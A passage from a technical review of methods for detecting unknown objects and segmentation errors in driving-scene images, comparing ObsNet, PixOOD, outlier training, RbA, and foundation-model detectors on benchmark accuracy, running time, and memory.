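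Training starts with 20,000 iterations on the segmentation loss alone, followed by 10,000 on the sum of the segmentation and error losses. Using both losses from the start didn't work. Because FSNet doesn't need a separate set of mistakes, both networks can learn from all the training images. Training on a fifth of the images lowered the AP for errors from 67.83% to 65.48% with the segmentation network FCN-8, and from 57.84% to 50.64% with DeepLab-v2.

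On Cityscapes with FCN-8, the AP of 67.83% compares with 50.31% for the MSP and 55.53% for SynthCP. Removing the predicted labels from the input lowered the AP to 45.85%, below that of the MSP. Removing the segmentation network's encoder features lowered it to 52.77%, removing the image to 60.01%, and removing the entropy only to 67.20%. It makes sense that the labels matter so much, because a network can't easily detect a wrong label without having that label as input.

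Joint training didn't reduce segmentation quality, but the mean IoU was only about 30% with FCN-8 and 33% with DeepLab-v2, so the detector had many mistakes to learn from. A network with a mean IoU of 80% would make far fewer, and FSNet doesn't induce additional ones.

FSNet's "out-distribution" tests use BDD100K and Mapillary, evaluated on the same 19 classes. FSNet had the best AP for errors on both. These results are good evidence that it can find mistakes on unfamiliar streets, but they don't show whether it can find unknown objects.

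### Errors and unknown objects

An error detector can fail as an OOD detector by flagging known objects that the main network gets wrong, or by missing unknown objects that have little in common with the mistakes it was trained on.

Besnier and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to the provoked errors. They argue that an attack inside a random shape imitates an unknown object because it pushes the network just beyond the boundaries of its classes, into regions far from the training data. In their supplementary material, they add that any label the network gives an unknown object is wrong, so an error detector should flag the object anyway. They expect false alarms on known objects to decrease as segmentation networks improve.

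The second argument would be conclusive if the error detector were perfect. But a real detector learns from examples, and an attacked patch of road is still road, with faint noise added. Experiments are needed to show whether a sofa on the road produces similar features inside the network.

The CamVid-OOD results don't show clearly how well ObsNet detects unknown objects, because they combine ordinary mistakes with unknown objects. The segmentation network mislabels about 18% of the pixels in these images, and the one pasted animal in each image probably accounts for only part of that. ObsNet's AUROC is also nearly the same on the original CamVid images, which contain no pasted animals (90.3%, compared with 90.9% on CamVid-OOD).

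A follow-up, *Instance-Aware Observer Network for Out-of-Distribution Object Segmentation* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2022), gives a cleaner test by counting only the animals' pixels as positives. ObsNet's AUROC was 87.9%, compared with 76.7% for the MSP, so it does detect unknown objects, and its lead is larger than in the mixed test. But its AP was only 22.72%, so many of its highest scores fall on known objects and background.

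The provoked errors also help more on some datasets than on others, lowering FPR95 by 9.6 points on CamVid-OOD, 5.4 on StreetHazards and 2.1 on BDD-Anomaly. The gain is largest where the unknown objects are pasted in and smallest where they are real. An attacked shape and a pasted animal both have an artificial border, so ObsNet may partly be learning to detect those borders. But the ablations don't test this explanation, and the datasets differ in other ways too.

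### One score per object

The follow-up also tries to remove the false alarms. Besnier and colleagues add a third network, Mask R-CNN, which outlines individual objects, and ignore the class it assigns to each of them. If $u$ is ObsNet's error map and $m_i$ is a mask that is 1 on object $i$ and 0 elsewhere, the object's anomaly score is the average of $u$ over the mask:

$$a_i = \frac{\sum_{h,w} u_{hw}\, m_{i,hw}}{\sum_{h,w} m_{i,hw}}$$

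The method discards everything outside the masks and any object smaller than 256 pixels. Averaging the scores within each mask reduces the effect of edges. If a fifth of a car's pixels lie near its edge and score 0.9 while the rest score 0.1, the car's average is 0.26, well below that of an animal whose pixels all score 0.8.

The next table gives results, in percent, for CamVid-OOD when only the animals count as positives. COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs with outlines for 80 kinds of object.

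| Source of the masks | FPR95 | AP | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ObsNet alone) | 40.5 | 22.7 | 87.9 |
| Mask R-CNN trained on Cityscapes | 31.3 | 49.4 | 92.3 |
| Mask R-CNN trained on COCO | 8.7 | 70.1 | 97.3 |
| Human labels | 1.0 | 90.5 | 99.7 |

With perfect masks, ObsNet separates animals from known objects almost without error, so most of its false alarms lie at edges and in the background. But perfect masks require someone to have already outlined the unknown object. The COCO result is also less impressive than it looks, because that version of Mask R-CNN had learned to outline some of the supposedly unknown objects. COCO includes bears, cows, elephants, giraffes, horses, sheep and zebras, which are 7 of the 19 species in CamVid-OOD.

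The version trained on Cityscapes is a fairer test, and it found too few of the animals for Besnier and colleagues to compute FPR95 for whole objects. On BDD-Anomaly and StreetHazards, both versions found too few unknown objects to compute it. An object that Mask R-CNN misses is missing from the final result even if ObsNet gave it a high score, which is a serious weakness in a safety system.

### Robusta's generated outliers

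Training ObsNet on images that contain strange objects, instead of faint noise, can also improve it. In *Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation*, Hariat, Laurent and colleagues (2023) insert the outlines of outlier objects, such as bears, cows and rocks, into existing label maps. They then train ObsNet on images generated from these maps by Robusta, a network that turns label maps into street scenes.

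Robusta can generate only the classes it was trained on, so each outline needs a known label. The paper gives this label as "humans" in one place and "cars" in another. The resulting objects probably have unfamiliar shapes but fairly familiar textures, which may limit how well they represent real unknown objects.

Robusta runs only before ObsNet is trained, so unlike SynthCP's generator, it adds nothing to the running time. Replacing the provoked errors with Robusta's images raised ObsNet's AP from 10.91% to 15.60% on StreetHazards and from 1.71% to 5.53% on BDD-Anomaly.

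Hariat and colleagues also trained a network to mark the inserted outliers directly, instead of predicting where the segmentation is wrong. This allows a rough comparison of the two training targets, in percent:

| Training target, with Robusta's images | StreetHazards, AP | StreetHazards, FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly, AP | BDD-Anomaly, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 13.58 | 13.05 | 2.45 | 20.06 |
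| Segmentation errors (ObsNet) | 15.60 | 14.81 | 5.53 | 14.51 |

ObsNet, which predicts errors, does better than the network trained on outliers on three of the four measures, even though the test is about unknown objects. This may be because a network trained on outliers can learn the peculiarities of the inserted shapes, while errors are more varied. But ObsNet may also do better because it can use the segmentation network's features, which the other network doesn't seem to have.

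### Training needs and frozen networks

The 2021 table by Besnier and colleagues lists an unbalanced training set as the drawback of auxiliary networks, and the experiments with ConfidNet support this. The table also lists ObsNet as having no special training needs, but ObsNet requires training a second full-size network and choosing the attack strength $\varepsilon$. Besnier and colleagues compared values of $\varepsilon$ on CamVid-OOD, where only the test images contain animals, so the choice of 0.02 seems to have relied on the unknown objects in the test set. Yet the table lists the need for OOD data as a drawback of ODIN and not of ObsNet. In ObsNet's favour, Besnier and colleagues report that even a large $\varepsilon$ gave reasonable results.

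An auxiliary network could also predict errors in depth estimation, with the size of the error in the predicted distance as its target. ConfidNet's target, the probability assigned to the true class, would not apply because pixels in depth estimation have no true class.

Newer detectors still use frozen networks, but some have no trained error predictor. Nayal and colleagues score pixels without further training, using the features of a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images. The confidence branch is still used as a reference method, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe it in their analysis of image classifiers. A small head trained on the errors of a strong frozen network would probably have too few mistakes to learn from, as ConfidNet does, unless its training also included provoked errors or outlier images.

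## Families that came to the front later

The 2021 table has no rows for detectors that measure distances between features, train on outlier images, classify whole regions or use a foundation model. Some of these ideas had already been published by 2021, but the methods built on them have improved a lot since. PixOOD, which measures feature distances, ranked first on LostAndFound when de Martino and colleagues wrote about it in 2026.

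### Distances between features

A segmentation network reduces everything it has computed about a pixel to 19 logits. The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues introduced for whole images in 2018, uses the features of an inner layer instead, often several hundred numbers per position. It measures how far they lie from the average of the nearest class:

$$A_i = \min_c \; (f_i - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} (f_i - \mu_c)$$

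Here $f_i$ is the feature vector at position $i$, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ in the training images, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and which vary together. Its inverse puts the features on a common scale. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second.

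Keeping separate averages for every position in the image, as Angus and colleagues did, takes many times more memory than using the same averages everywhere. The table assumes 19 classes, a grid of 128 by 256 positions and four bytes per number.

| Stored statistics | 512 features | 32 features |
|---|---|---|
| One average per class | 39 KB | 2.4 KB |
| One average per class and position | 1.3 GB | 80 MB |
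| One covariance matrix | 1.0 MB | 4 KB |
| One covariance matrix per position | 34 GB | 134 MB |

Angus and colleagues cut the number of features to 32, which makes it practical to use averages for every position but discards information. Using one average per class for the whole image avoids this loss.

The amount of computation is small. The heaviest step multiplies each feature vector by a 512-by-512 matrix, which takes 8.6 billion multiplications over the whole grid. A single 3-by-3 convolution with 64 channels at full resolution takes nine times as many.

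The accuracy of the Mahalanobis distance varies a great deal between test sets. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) compared several scores on one DeepLabv3+ network. On LostAndFound, the Mahalanobis distance had an AP of 48% and an FPR95 of 27%, against 46% and 35% for softmax entropy. On 30 Cityscapes images with pasted objects, its AP was 55%, against 28% for entropy. But *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues) lists its AP as only 22.5% on the validation images of RoadAnomaly21, against 40.4% for the MSP.

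*Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues, 2019) gives one likely reason for the weak results. Inner layers work at reduced resolution, so one feature vector often covers pixels of several classes. At an eighth of the height and width, it covers 64 pixels. If half of them show road and half pavement, the vector may be far from the average for either class, in which case the detector flags an ordinary kerb.

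A single average also represents varied classes poorly. If most buildings in the training images have either brick walls or glass fronts, the average for buildings lies between the two, and an unknown object may lie there too.

### How PixOOD works

PixOOD, by Vojíř and colleagues, represents each class by 1,000 prototypes instead of one average, so brick and glass can each have their own. The prototypes come from clustering the feature vectors of the training images. The features come from DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from a broad collection of images without labels and stays frozen here. As de Martino and colleagues describe it, PixOOD processes an image in five steps:

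1. DINOv2 divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a feature vector $z$.
2. A small four-layer network computes a logit $f_c(z)$ for every known class $c$.
3. For every class, the detector finds the nearest prototype $k_c$ and measures the distance $d(z, k_c)$.
4. It takes the pair $z_c = (f_c(z), d(z,k_c))$ and computes a likelihood ratio $r(z_c)$, which compares how probable the pair is for known patches of class $c$ with how probable it is for outliers.
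5. A lookup table converts the ratio to $F_c$, the share of training patches of class $c$ whose ratio is no higher.

The anomaly score depends on the class that explains the patch best:

$$A = 1 - \max_c F_c\big(r(z_c)\big)$$

PixOOD fits a Gaussian distribution to the pairs of each class. Step 4 therefore still uses a Mahalanobis distance, but in two dimensions instead of 512, so each covariance matrix has only four entries.

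Using both the logit and the distance to the prototypes helps when they disagree. A sheet of cardboard might get a high logit for road and still lie far from every road prototype, a combination that should be rare among real road patches. Under the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test with the same false alarm rate catches more outliers than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. But this guarantee holds only if the outlier distribution is correct, and PixOOD has to assume one because it never trains on outliers.

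The lookup table makes it possible to bound how many patches of each class a threshold flags. A patch scores 0.99 or more only if $F_c$ is at most 0.01 for every class, including its own. By definition, about 1% of a class's training patches have an $F_c$ that low, so a threshold of 0.99 flags at most about 1% of each class. Raw logits and distances don't provide such a bound. The bound may not hold on streets that look different from the training images.

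The small version of DINOv2 outputs 384 numbers per patch, so 19,000 prototypes take 29 MB. Comparing every prototype with every patch of a 2048 by 1024 image takes 78 billion multiplications, about as many as the full-resolution convolution mentioned above. De Martino and colleagues also compute the scores of steps 4 and 5 in advance, on a grid of 200 by 200 values for each class. The grids take only 3 MB, and looking up a score replaces the slow calculation on the CPU. With this and other changes, PixOOD runs in real time at reduced resolution.

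PixOOD needs labelled images of known classes but no examples of outliers, so moving it to a new setting is fairly simple. De Martino and colleagues adapted it to railways by training on railway scenes.

Its main limitation is the size of the patches, since a distant obstacle may fill only part of one. When de Martino and colleagues switched to the newer DINOv3, which uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, AP on the road area of LostAndFound fell by 8.6 points to 78.86%, and FPR95 rose by 12.8 points to 14.61%. They attribute the drop to the larger patches. Replacing the largest DINOv2 with the smallest barely reduced accuracy on that test.

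### Training with outlier images

Another approach is to train the network on examples of unknown objects. In 2018, Bevandić and colleagues trained a separate network to distinguish driving images from ImageNet photographs. Because ImageNet also contains cars and buildings, they sampled the two sources equally often. Cars appear in about 1% of ImageNet photographs but in almost every driving image, so they appear in training far more often as normal than as outliers.

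This produced a detector that worked for whole unfamiliar images but poorly for unfamiliar objects within a driving scene. On driving images with animals pasted in at their original size, its AP was 2.4%. None of its training images had a border between known and unknown content. When Bevandić and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects into the driving images during training, AP rose to 78.6%. On eight photographs of real animals near roads, the new version reached only 25.6%, though the MSP of their segmentation network scored below 7%.

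The following year, Bevandić and colleagues combined segmentation and outlier detection in one network. It has a shared body and two output heads, one for the 19 classes and one for the probability that a pixel is an outlier. The class head trains only on driving images, while the outlier head also trains on outlier images. Where the outlier probability exceeds a threshold, it overrides the class label.

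They compared this with three other ways to use the same outliers: treating them as a twentieth class, giving each class an independent yes-or-no output, and training the network to give outliers equal probabilities for all 19 classes. The table shows results, in percent, on WildDash, a set of difficult driving images. In the LSUN test, about half the pixels belong to whole images of unrelated scenes, so random guessing would give an AP of about 50%.

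| Design | LSUN scenes, AP | Pasted animals, AP | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outlier training | 55.7 | 6.0 | 49.1 |
| Twentieth class | 98.9 | 33.6 | 45.6 |
| Independent outputs | 98.8 | 57.3 | 42.7 |
| Equal probabilities | 99.5 | 41.7 | 46.7 |
| Two heads | 99.3 | 46.8 | 47.4 |

Outlier training improves detection under every design, but it always lowers segmentation quality. The two-head design loses the least, 1.7 points. Its class head never trains on outliers, but segmentation still suffers because the outlier head changes the features the two heads share. The design with independent outputs detects the most animals but is the worst at labeling known objects.

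### Entropy maximization

Chan and colleagues take an already trained segmentation network and fine-tune it to be uncertain about outliers. With $p_k$ as the softmax probabilities and $y$ as the correct class, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the usual classification loss. The right-hand term, the outlier loss, is lowest when all classes are equally probable, which also maximizes entropy. For an outlier pixel with a logit of 6 for road and 0 for the other 18 classes, the outlier loss is 5.73. Equal probabilities would reduce it to $\log 19$, or 2.94.

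The outliers were photographs from COCO without any Cityscapes classes. Each round of training mixed 297 of them into the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. Four rounds were enough for DeepLabv3+, while DualGCN, a weaker segmentation network, trained for 11. The anomaly score is still the softmax entropy, and the table shows how it changed, in percent.

| Network | LostAndFound, AP | LostAndFound, FPR95 | Cityscapes, mean IoU |
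|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ before | 46 | 35 | 90 |
| DeepLabv3+ after | 76 | 9 | 89 |
| DualGCN before | 36 | 30 | 80 |
| DualGCN after | 51 | 12 | 76 |

The large drop in FPR95 matters most here, because the maximum logit hardly improved FPR95 on this dataset. Segmentation quality fell by four points with DualGCN, so Chan and colleagues' description of the loss as marginal is true only of DeepLabv3+.

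They also add a filter for false alarms. It groups flagged pixels into connected patches, computes 83 numbers for each, such as its size and average entropy, and uses logistic regression to decide whether the patch is a real object. With the threshold at 30% of the maximum entropy, the fine-tuned network produced 8,068 false patches on LostAndFound and missed 191 objects. The filter cut the false patches to 290 but raised the misses to 308.

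Chan and colleagues compare the resulting 598 errors with 1,242 for the original network at its best threshold. The filter reduced the original network's errors to 714 without outlier training, so most of the improvement doesn't require that training. However, the filter was trained on the flagged patches of LostAndFound itself, with one left out at a time for testing. Its training data therefore included unknown objects from the test set, an advantage it wouldn't have in a car.

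DenseHybrid, which Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić published in 2022, combines the outlier probability from an outlier head with an estimate of how likely the pixel is under the distribution of known pixels. It adds this estimate because a head that learns only to separate known pixels from a set of outliers may respond unpredictably to something unlike either. Both values come from shared features, so the detector still needs only one pass. On the hidden SegmentMeIfYouCan test images, it reached an AP of 78.0% and an FPR95 of 9.8% on RoadAnomaly21, and 87.1% and 0.2% on RoadObstacle21.

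These single-network designs add little computation or memory at test time. Entropy maximization changes only the weights, so it takes exactly as much time and memory as ordinary softmax entropy. An outlier head adds a small output layer. The separate network that Bevandić and colleagues built in 2018 adds more because it needs its own forward pass. An outlier head doesn't depend on class probabilities, so it could also be used in a depth network.

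### Does the detector only learn the outliers it has seen?

No set of training outliers contains everything that might appear on a road, so a detector may recognise only objects like the outliers it was trained on.

An experiment by Chan and colleagues supports this concern. Before using COCO, they fine-tuned DeepLabv3+ on the void regions of Cityscapes. The network became better at finding void objects in new Cityscapes images, but its AP on LostAndFound fell from 46% to 17% because entropy also rose on many ordinary pixels. They conclude that the void regions lack variety. Void regions can still help in other designs, such as SynBoost and the void classifier in Fishyscapes.

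The choice of outliers affects results even when they all come from COCO. Rai and colleagues trained DenseHybrid and their own Mask2Anomaly, which classifies whole regions, on two random sets of 300 COCO images. The table shows AP, in percent, on validation images.

| Test set | DenseHybrid, set 1 | DenseHybrid, set 2 | Mask2Anomaly, set 1 | Mask2Anomaly, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 53.0 | 60.6 | 95.5 | 92.0 |
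| RoadObstacle21 | 66.9 | 79.6 | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 56.9 | 48.0 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 52.6 | 54.2 | 90.5 | 85.6 |

DenseHybrid's AP changes by up to 12.7 points between the two sets of outlier photographs, and the set that works better on RoadObstacle21 works worse on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Mask2Anomaly is more stable, though two sets are too few to measure the variation precisely. Many published comparisons report a single training run, so a lead of a few points between methods that use outliers may be due to the choice of photographs.

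A detector can also learn to recognise how outliers were inserted into an image. Bevandić and colleagues tested this by pasting known objects, which a detector of unknown objects should ignore, into street scenes. When they pasted objects from Vistas, another driving dataset, into Cityscapes images, their detector marked the pasted pixels with an AP of 34.1%, compared with 7.4% for the MSP. They concede that part of its success with pasted animals comes from recognising the pasting.

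The choice of known images also matters. When Bevandić and colleagues trained the detector on Cityscapes and whole ImageNet photographs, it flagged 94% of the pixels in Vistas as unknown, although Vistas shows ordinary streets. Cityscapes images all come from the same camera, so the detector could separate them from ImageNet without learning much about streets. When they trained it on Vistas instead, whose images come from many cameras and places, it flagged only 0.01% of the pixels in Cityscapes.

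Outlier training is still a reasonable choice despite these experiments. Chan and colleagues trained on everyday photographs and saw a large gain when they tested on crates, tyres and pallets on German roads. But they acknowledge that some test objects resemble the training outliers, as dogs resemble cats. A high score on a benchmark with animals and furniture is weaker evidence that a detector will find a strip of torn tyre or spilled oil.

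### Regions that no known class claims

Unlike a network that classifies single pixels, Mask2Former can leave a pixel unclaimed by every known class. It starts with a set of learned vectors called queries, usually 100, and each query proposes a region and classifies it. If $M_n$ is the degree to which a pixel belongs to the region of query $n$, from 0 to 1, and $P_{nk}$ is the probability that the region shows class $k$, the pixel's score for that class is

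$$L_k = \sum_{n=1}^{100} P_{nk} \, M_n$$

The scores don't have to add up to one. If every region leaves a pixel out, all 19 are close to zero.

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, found that most classes have one query that specialises in them. When they kept only that query for each class, most classes kept their segmentation quality, and only rare ones such as train, truck and bus lost much. The queries therefore behave like separate yes-or-no classifiers. The anomaly score, whose name stands for "rejected by all", adds up their answers:

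$$A_{\text{RbA}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{19} \tanh(L_k)$$

The function $\tanh$ keeps each term below 1. Adding the terms instead of taking the largest makes a difference at the edges between classes, as these invented scores show:

| Pixel | Class scores above zero | Negative of the largest score | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | road 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.74 |
| Edge of the road | road 0.5, pavement 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.92 |
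| Unclear background | four classes at 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.79 |
| Unknown object | three classes at 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

The edge and the background look more anomalous than the road when only the largest score is used, but with the sum, only the unknown object does. Nayal and colleagues derive the sum from the probability that no class applies, but the 19 terms can add up to more than 1, so the result is best treated as a ranking rather than a probability.

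RbA can be trained with outliers but does not need them. Nayal and colleagues paste objects from 300 COCO images into 10% of Cityscapes images and fine-tune the network to lower its class scores on those objects. They update only the last layers, which hold 0.21% of the weights. This lowered mean IoU on Cityscapes from 82.25% to 82.20%, whereas fine-tuning the same network with PEBAL, another method that uses outliers, lowered it to 75.32%.

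The next table separates the effects of the score, the outliers and the backbone, with values in percent. Swin-B is a transformer, and ResNet-101 is a convolutional network.

| Score and backbone | Outliers | Road Anomaly, AP | Road Anomaly, FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, AP | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, Swin-B | no | 77.3 | 16.9 | 58.5 | 22.1 |
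| RbA, Swin-B | no | 78.5 | 11.8 | 61.0 | 10.6 |
| RbA, Swin-B | yes | 85.4 | 6.9 | 70.8 | 6.3 |
| RbA, ResNet-101 | no | 38.1 | 82.7 | 30.1 | 26.3 |
| RbA, ResNet-101 | yes | 61.9 | 37.2 | 47.1 | 12.7 |

On Swin-B, RbA has a slightly higher AP than the maximum logit, but it halves the false alarms on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. The backbone matters much more than the score. With ResNet-101 and trained without outliers, RbA flags 83% of the normal pixels in Road Anomaly at the 95% threshold. Much of the performance credited to mask decoders may therefore come from the large transformers usually paired with them. Zöngür's results are consistent with this, since a plain energy score on Mask2Former with Swin-L mostly kept up with RbA.

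Mask2Anomaly, by Rai and colleagues, also builds on Mask2Former. It uses the largest class score instead of the sum, $A = 1 - \max_k L_k$, and relies on a training loss that pushes known and unknown pixels apart by a margin. Replacing this loss with ordinary binary cross-entropy lowered AP on Fishyscapes Lost & Found from 69.4% to 63.2% and raised FPR95 from 9.5% to 71.6%. Mask2Anomaly's segmentation was no worse than Mask2Former's, with a mean IoU of 78.8% compared with 77.4%.

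Rai and colleagues show Mask2Anomaly missing tiny objects and flagging potholes, which their labels count as normal, though a driver might prefer to have them flagged. A more basic weakness of mask decoders is that they can detect an unknown object only if no query for a known class confidently matches it. If the query for cars confidently matches an auto-rickshaw, neither formula will detect it.

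RbA itself adds almost no computation or memory use, but the network it runs on adds both. The decoders include deformable attention layers, which gather information from several resolutions, and layers that refine the queries. In the version that Nayal and colleagues use, the backbone holds about 93% of the weights, so the decoders add little to the memory for weights. Nayal and colleagues found that using one query refinement layer instead of the usual nine reduces computation and improves detection of unknown objects, though nine layers give better segmentation.

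Enlarging all 100 masks to 2048 by 1024 pixels before combining them takes 839 MB, over five times as much as ordinary logits. Combining them at a quarter of the height and width and enlarging only the 19 class maps gives nearly the same result in 159 MB. De Martino and colleagues say the amount of computation the decoder needs limits the use of these methods on embedded hardware. A depth network couldn't use these methods, because they look for pixels that fit none of the classes, and a depth network has no classes.

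### Borrowing a foundation model

Several recent detectors avoid training by combining large pretrained models. A 2025 detector by Nayal, Salloum and colleagues clusters the features of one such model, and two detectors from 2026 look for gaps in the road.

*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) uses SAM 2, which outlines whatever object a user points to. Nobody can point to an unknown object in advance, so the method points SAM 2 to the road. The prompt consists of three points near the bottom of the image that mark road, two near the top that mark background, and a box around the lower 70% of the image. SAM 2 returns several candidate outlines. Among those that cover over 10% of the image and touch its lower edge, the method keeps the one with the highest predicted quality.

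The anomaly score at pixel $i$ is $1 - \sigma(\ell_i)$, where $\ell_i$ is SAM 2's logit for road and $\sigma$ converts a logit into a probability. An obstacle appears as a hole in the segmented road, but so may a manhole cover or a patch of new asphalt. To remove these false positives, the method estimates depth with a second model, Depth Anything V2, and keeps only patches, such as a crate, whose depth differs from that of a ring of road around them.

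It therefore detects obstacles more than unknown classes, because a car on the road also counts as not road. The distinction may not matter for a planner that only has to avoid collisions. Varghese and colleagues report strong results on benchmarks that focus on the road, but they warn that an obstacle close to the car can lie under one of the points assumed to mark road. This is a serious weakness, because the closest obstacle leaves the least time to brake. The depth check could also discard a flat object, such as a plank.

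*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) builds on Mask2Former and an earlier method, Maskomaly. Maskomaly lowers the anomaly score inside the region of each confident query for a known class, then adds evidence from four queries that tend to respond to strange objects. Yan and Elger also search for gaps in the road by drawing a filled polygon around the road query's region and treating any part of the polygon outside that region as a candidate anomaly.

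Cars and pedestrians leave gaps too, so the method crops each candidate and passes it to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP compares the crop with a description of each Cityscapes class, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If one class gets a probability above 0.8, the candidate counts as known. Otherwise, its pixels get an anomaly score of 0.99.

CLIP's probabilities come from a softmax over the descriptions, which brings back the original problem. If the descriptions cover only the 19 classes, an unknown object might score above 0.8 for the class it resembles most. Yan and Elger's method can include extra descriptions, such as "something unusual in a driving scene", so that some of the probability can go to those instead.

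They report the highest AP of the methods they compare on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, and better results than Maskomaly on most measures. But "training-free" slightly overstates the case, because the method relies on query 20 marking the road and on queries 31, 32, 49 and 83 responding to strange objects. These query numbers are specific to one set of trained weights, and a newly trained Mask2Former could use different queries for these roles. Someone would then have to identify them again, which would probably require images of strange objects for the last four.

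Both methods avoid training but require more computation for each image. Varghese and colleagues run two large models on each image, and a car that needs class labels must also keep its segmentation network. Yan and Elger's method can reuse the segmentation network, but it adds CLIP and compares each candidate separately, so an image of a busy road takes longer to process than one of an empty road.

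De Martino and colleagues say large foundation models require too much computation for real-time use on embedded hardware. Their own results suggest that this depends on the model's size, because they exceeded their target of 25 frames a second on an embedded computer with the smallest version of DINOv2, which is also a foundation model.

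## Running time and memory, measured

The number of forward passes a detector needs roughly predicts its running time. MSP should take as long as one pass and ODIN as long as three or four, depending on whether the software skips the weight gradients. Some published timings are close to these predictions, but others differ by a factor of almost 50. Much of the difference seems to come from how researchers programmed and timed the detectors.

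### Passes and seconds

The entropy maximization paper by Chan and colleagues and a paper by Gummadi and colleagues both report times for several detectors on what appears to be the same network, DeepLabv3+ with a large WideResNet38 backbone. The columns headed "ratio" show each time divided by the MSP's time.

| Method | Forecast, in passes | Chan and colleagues, seconds | Ratio | Gummadi and colleagues, milliseconds | Ratio |
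|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1 | 1.52 | 1.0 | 24.5 | 1.0 |
| Entropy | 1 | 2.39 | 1.6 | 24.5 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble of three | 3 | not timed | | 73.5 | 3.0 |
| ODIN | 3 to 4 | 19.63 | 12.9 | 620.2 | 25.3 |
| Dropout sampling | one per sample | 33.48 | 22.0 | not timed | |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 72.54 | 47.7 | not timed | |
| MEMOS | 1, plus a small network | not timed | | 30.9 | 1.3 |

MEMOS, the detector that Gummadi and colleagues propose, is an auxiliary network that estimates where the predicted labels are wrong. It takes the entropy map and the predicted labels as input, but not the image.

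Chan and colleagues used the same input and network for every method, and timed each one from feeding in the image to having a score for every pixel. They don't give the hardware, the image size or the number of dropout samples, so the ratios are more useful than the seconds. The dropout result is consistent with about 22 samples, or fewer if computing the variance was also slow.

The forecast works well when the extra work consists of whole forward passes. Besnier and colleagues found ObsNet 21 times faster than 50 passes of dropout on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, but they give no times in milliseconds. The speed-up means that ObsNet takes about as long as 2.4 passes, compared with the forecast of two. The difference is plausible because ObsNet also has to process the features it receives from the segmentation network.

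ODIN takes 13 times as long as the MSP in one paper and 25 times as long in the other. Both ratios are far higher than its arithmetic suggests, and neither paper explains why. The formula that Chan and colleagues print takes a separate gradient for each pixel, but the version they timed must have used one altered image for all pixels, because it could not otherwise have run in 19.63 seconds.

Entropy was also unexpectedly slow. It needs the same single pass as the MSP but took 0.87 seconds longer, an increase of 57%. That is less than a second, as Chan and colleagues point out, but long enough for a car at 50 kilometres per hour to travel 12 metres. In Jung and colleagues' network, the standardized max logit (SML) added 0.87 milliseconds, a thousandth as much. Entropy needs somewhat more arithmetic than SML, but nowhere near a thousand times more. The most likely explanation is that Chan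 and colleagues computed entropy on the CPU. For a 2048 by 1024 image with 19 classes, 0.87 seconds comes to 22 nanoseconds per probability, which is plausible for a CPU but very slow for a graphics card.

The Mahalanobis distance is the slowest method in the table, even though it needs only one pass. Chan and colleagues give each class its own covariance matrix, so the detector needs 19 matrix products per position instead of one. With 512 features on a grid at an eighth of the image's height and width, that is 163 billion multiplications. A pass through the ResNet-101 network of Jung and colleagues takes 2,140 billion operations, so the distance should add a small fraction of a pass, but it added the time of 47 passes. Scoring at full resolution would increase the arithmetic, but slow code is probably also part of the reason.

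### Why the same network took 62 times as long

The MSP took 1.52 seconds in one paper and 24.5 milliseconds in the other. Different graphics cards can't easily explain a factor of 62, and the lower figure is hard to believe. Gummadi and colleagues used an RTX 3090, which can do at most about 35.6 trillion single-precision operations per second, or 872 billion in 24.5 milliseconds. That is well under half of what ResNet-101 needs at the same image size, and WideResNet38 is larger than ResNet-101.

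Half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32, could account for some of this, and a timer that stopped too early could account for the rest. A program queues work for the graphics card and can continue before the card finishes, so unless the program waits, the timer measures only how long it took to queue the work. Gummadi and colleagues don't state the precision or whether the program waited.

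If their ODIN figure is right and ODIN takes four passes' worth of arithmetic, a single pass takes 155 milliseconds. MEMOS would then run at about 6 frames per second, not the 30 to 40 they report. This is only a guess from their other numbers, but it would also explain why ODIN looks so slow next to the MSP.

Their table also lists exactly the same time for entropy and the MSP as for the bare network, so the timed code probably left out the scoring step, which Chan and colleagues included. The ensemble's entry is "24.5 × 3", which looks calculated rather than measured.

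A network's parameter count doesn't determine its running time. To check whether MEMOS helped only because it added weights, Gummadi and colleagues added ordinary convolution layers to the segmentation network until it had as many weights as the network and MEMOS together. This version took 816.9 milliseconds, compared with 30.9 for MEMOS, and they had to run it on a different card because the load was too high for the RTX 3090. A convolution uses each weight once at every position, so the number of operations also depends on resolution. A layer at full resolution does 64 times as many operations as the same layer at an eighth of the height and width.

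### Operations and milliseconds

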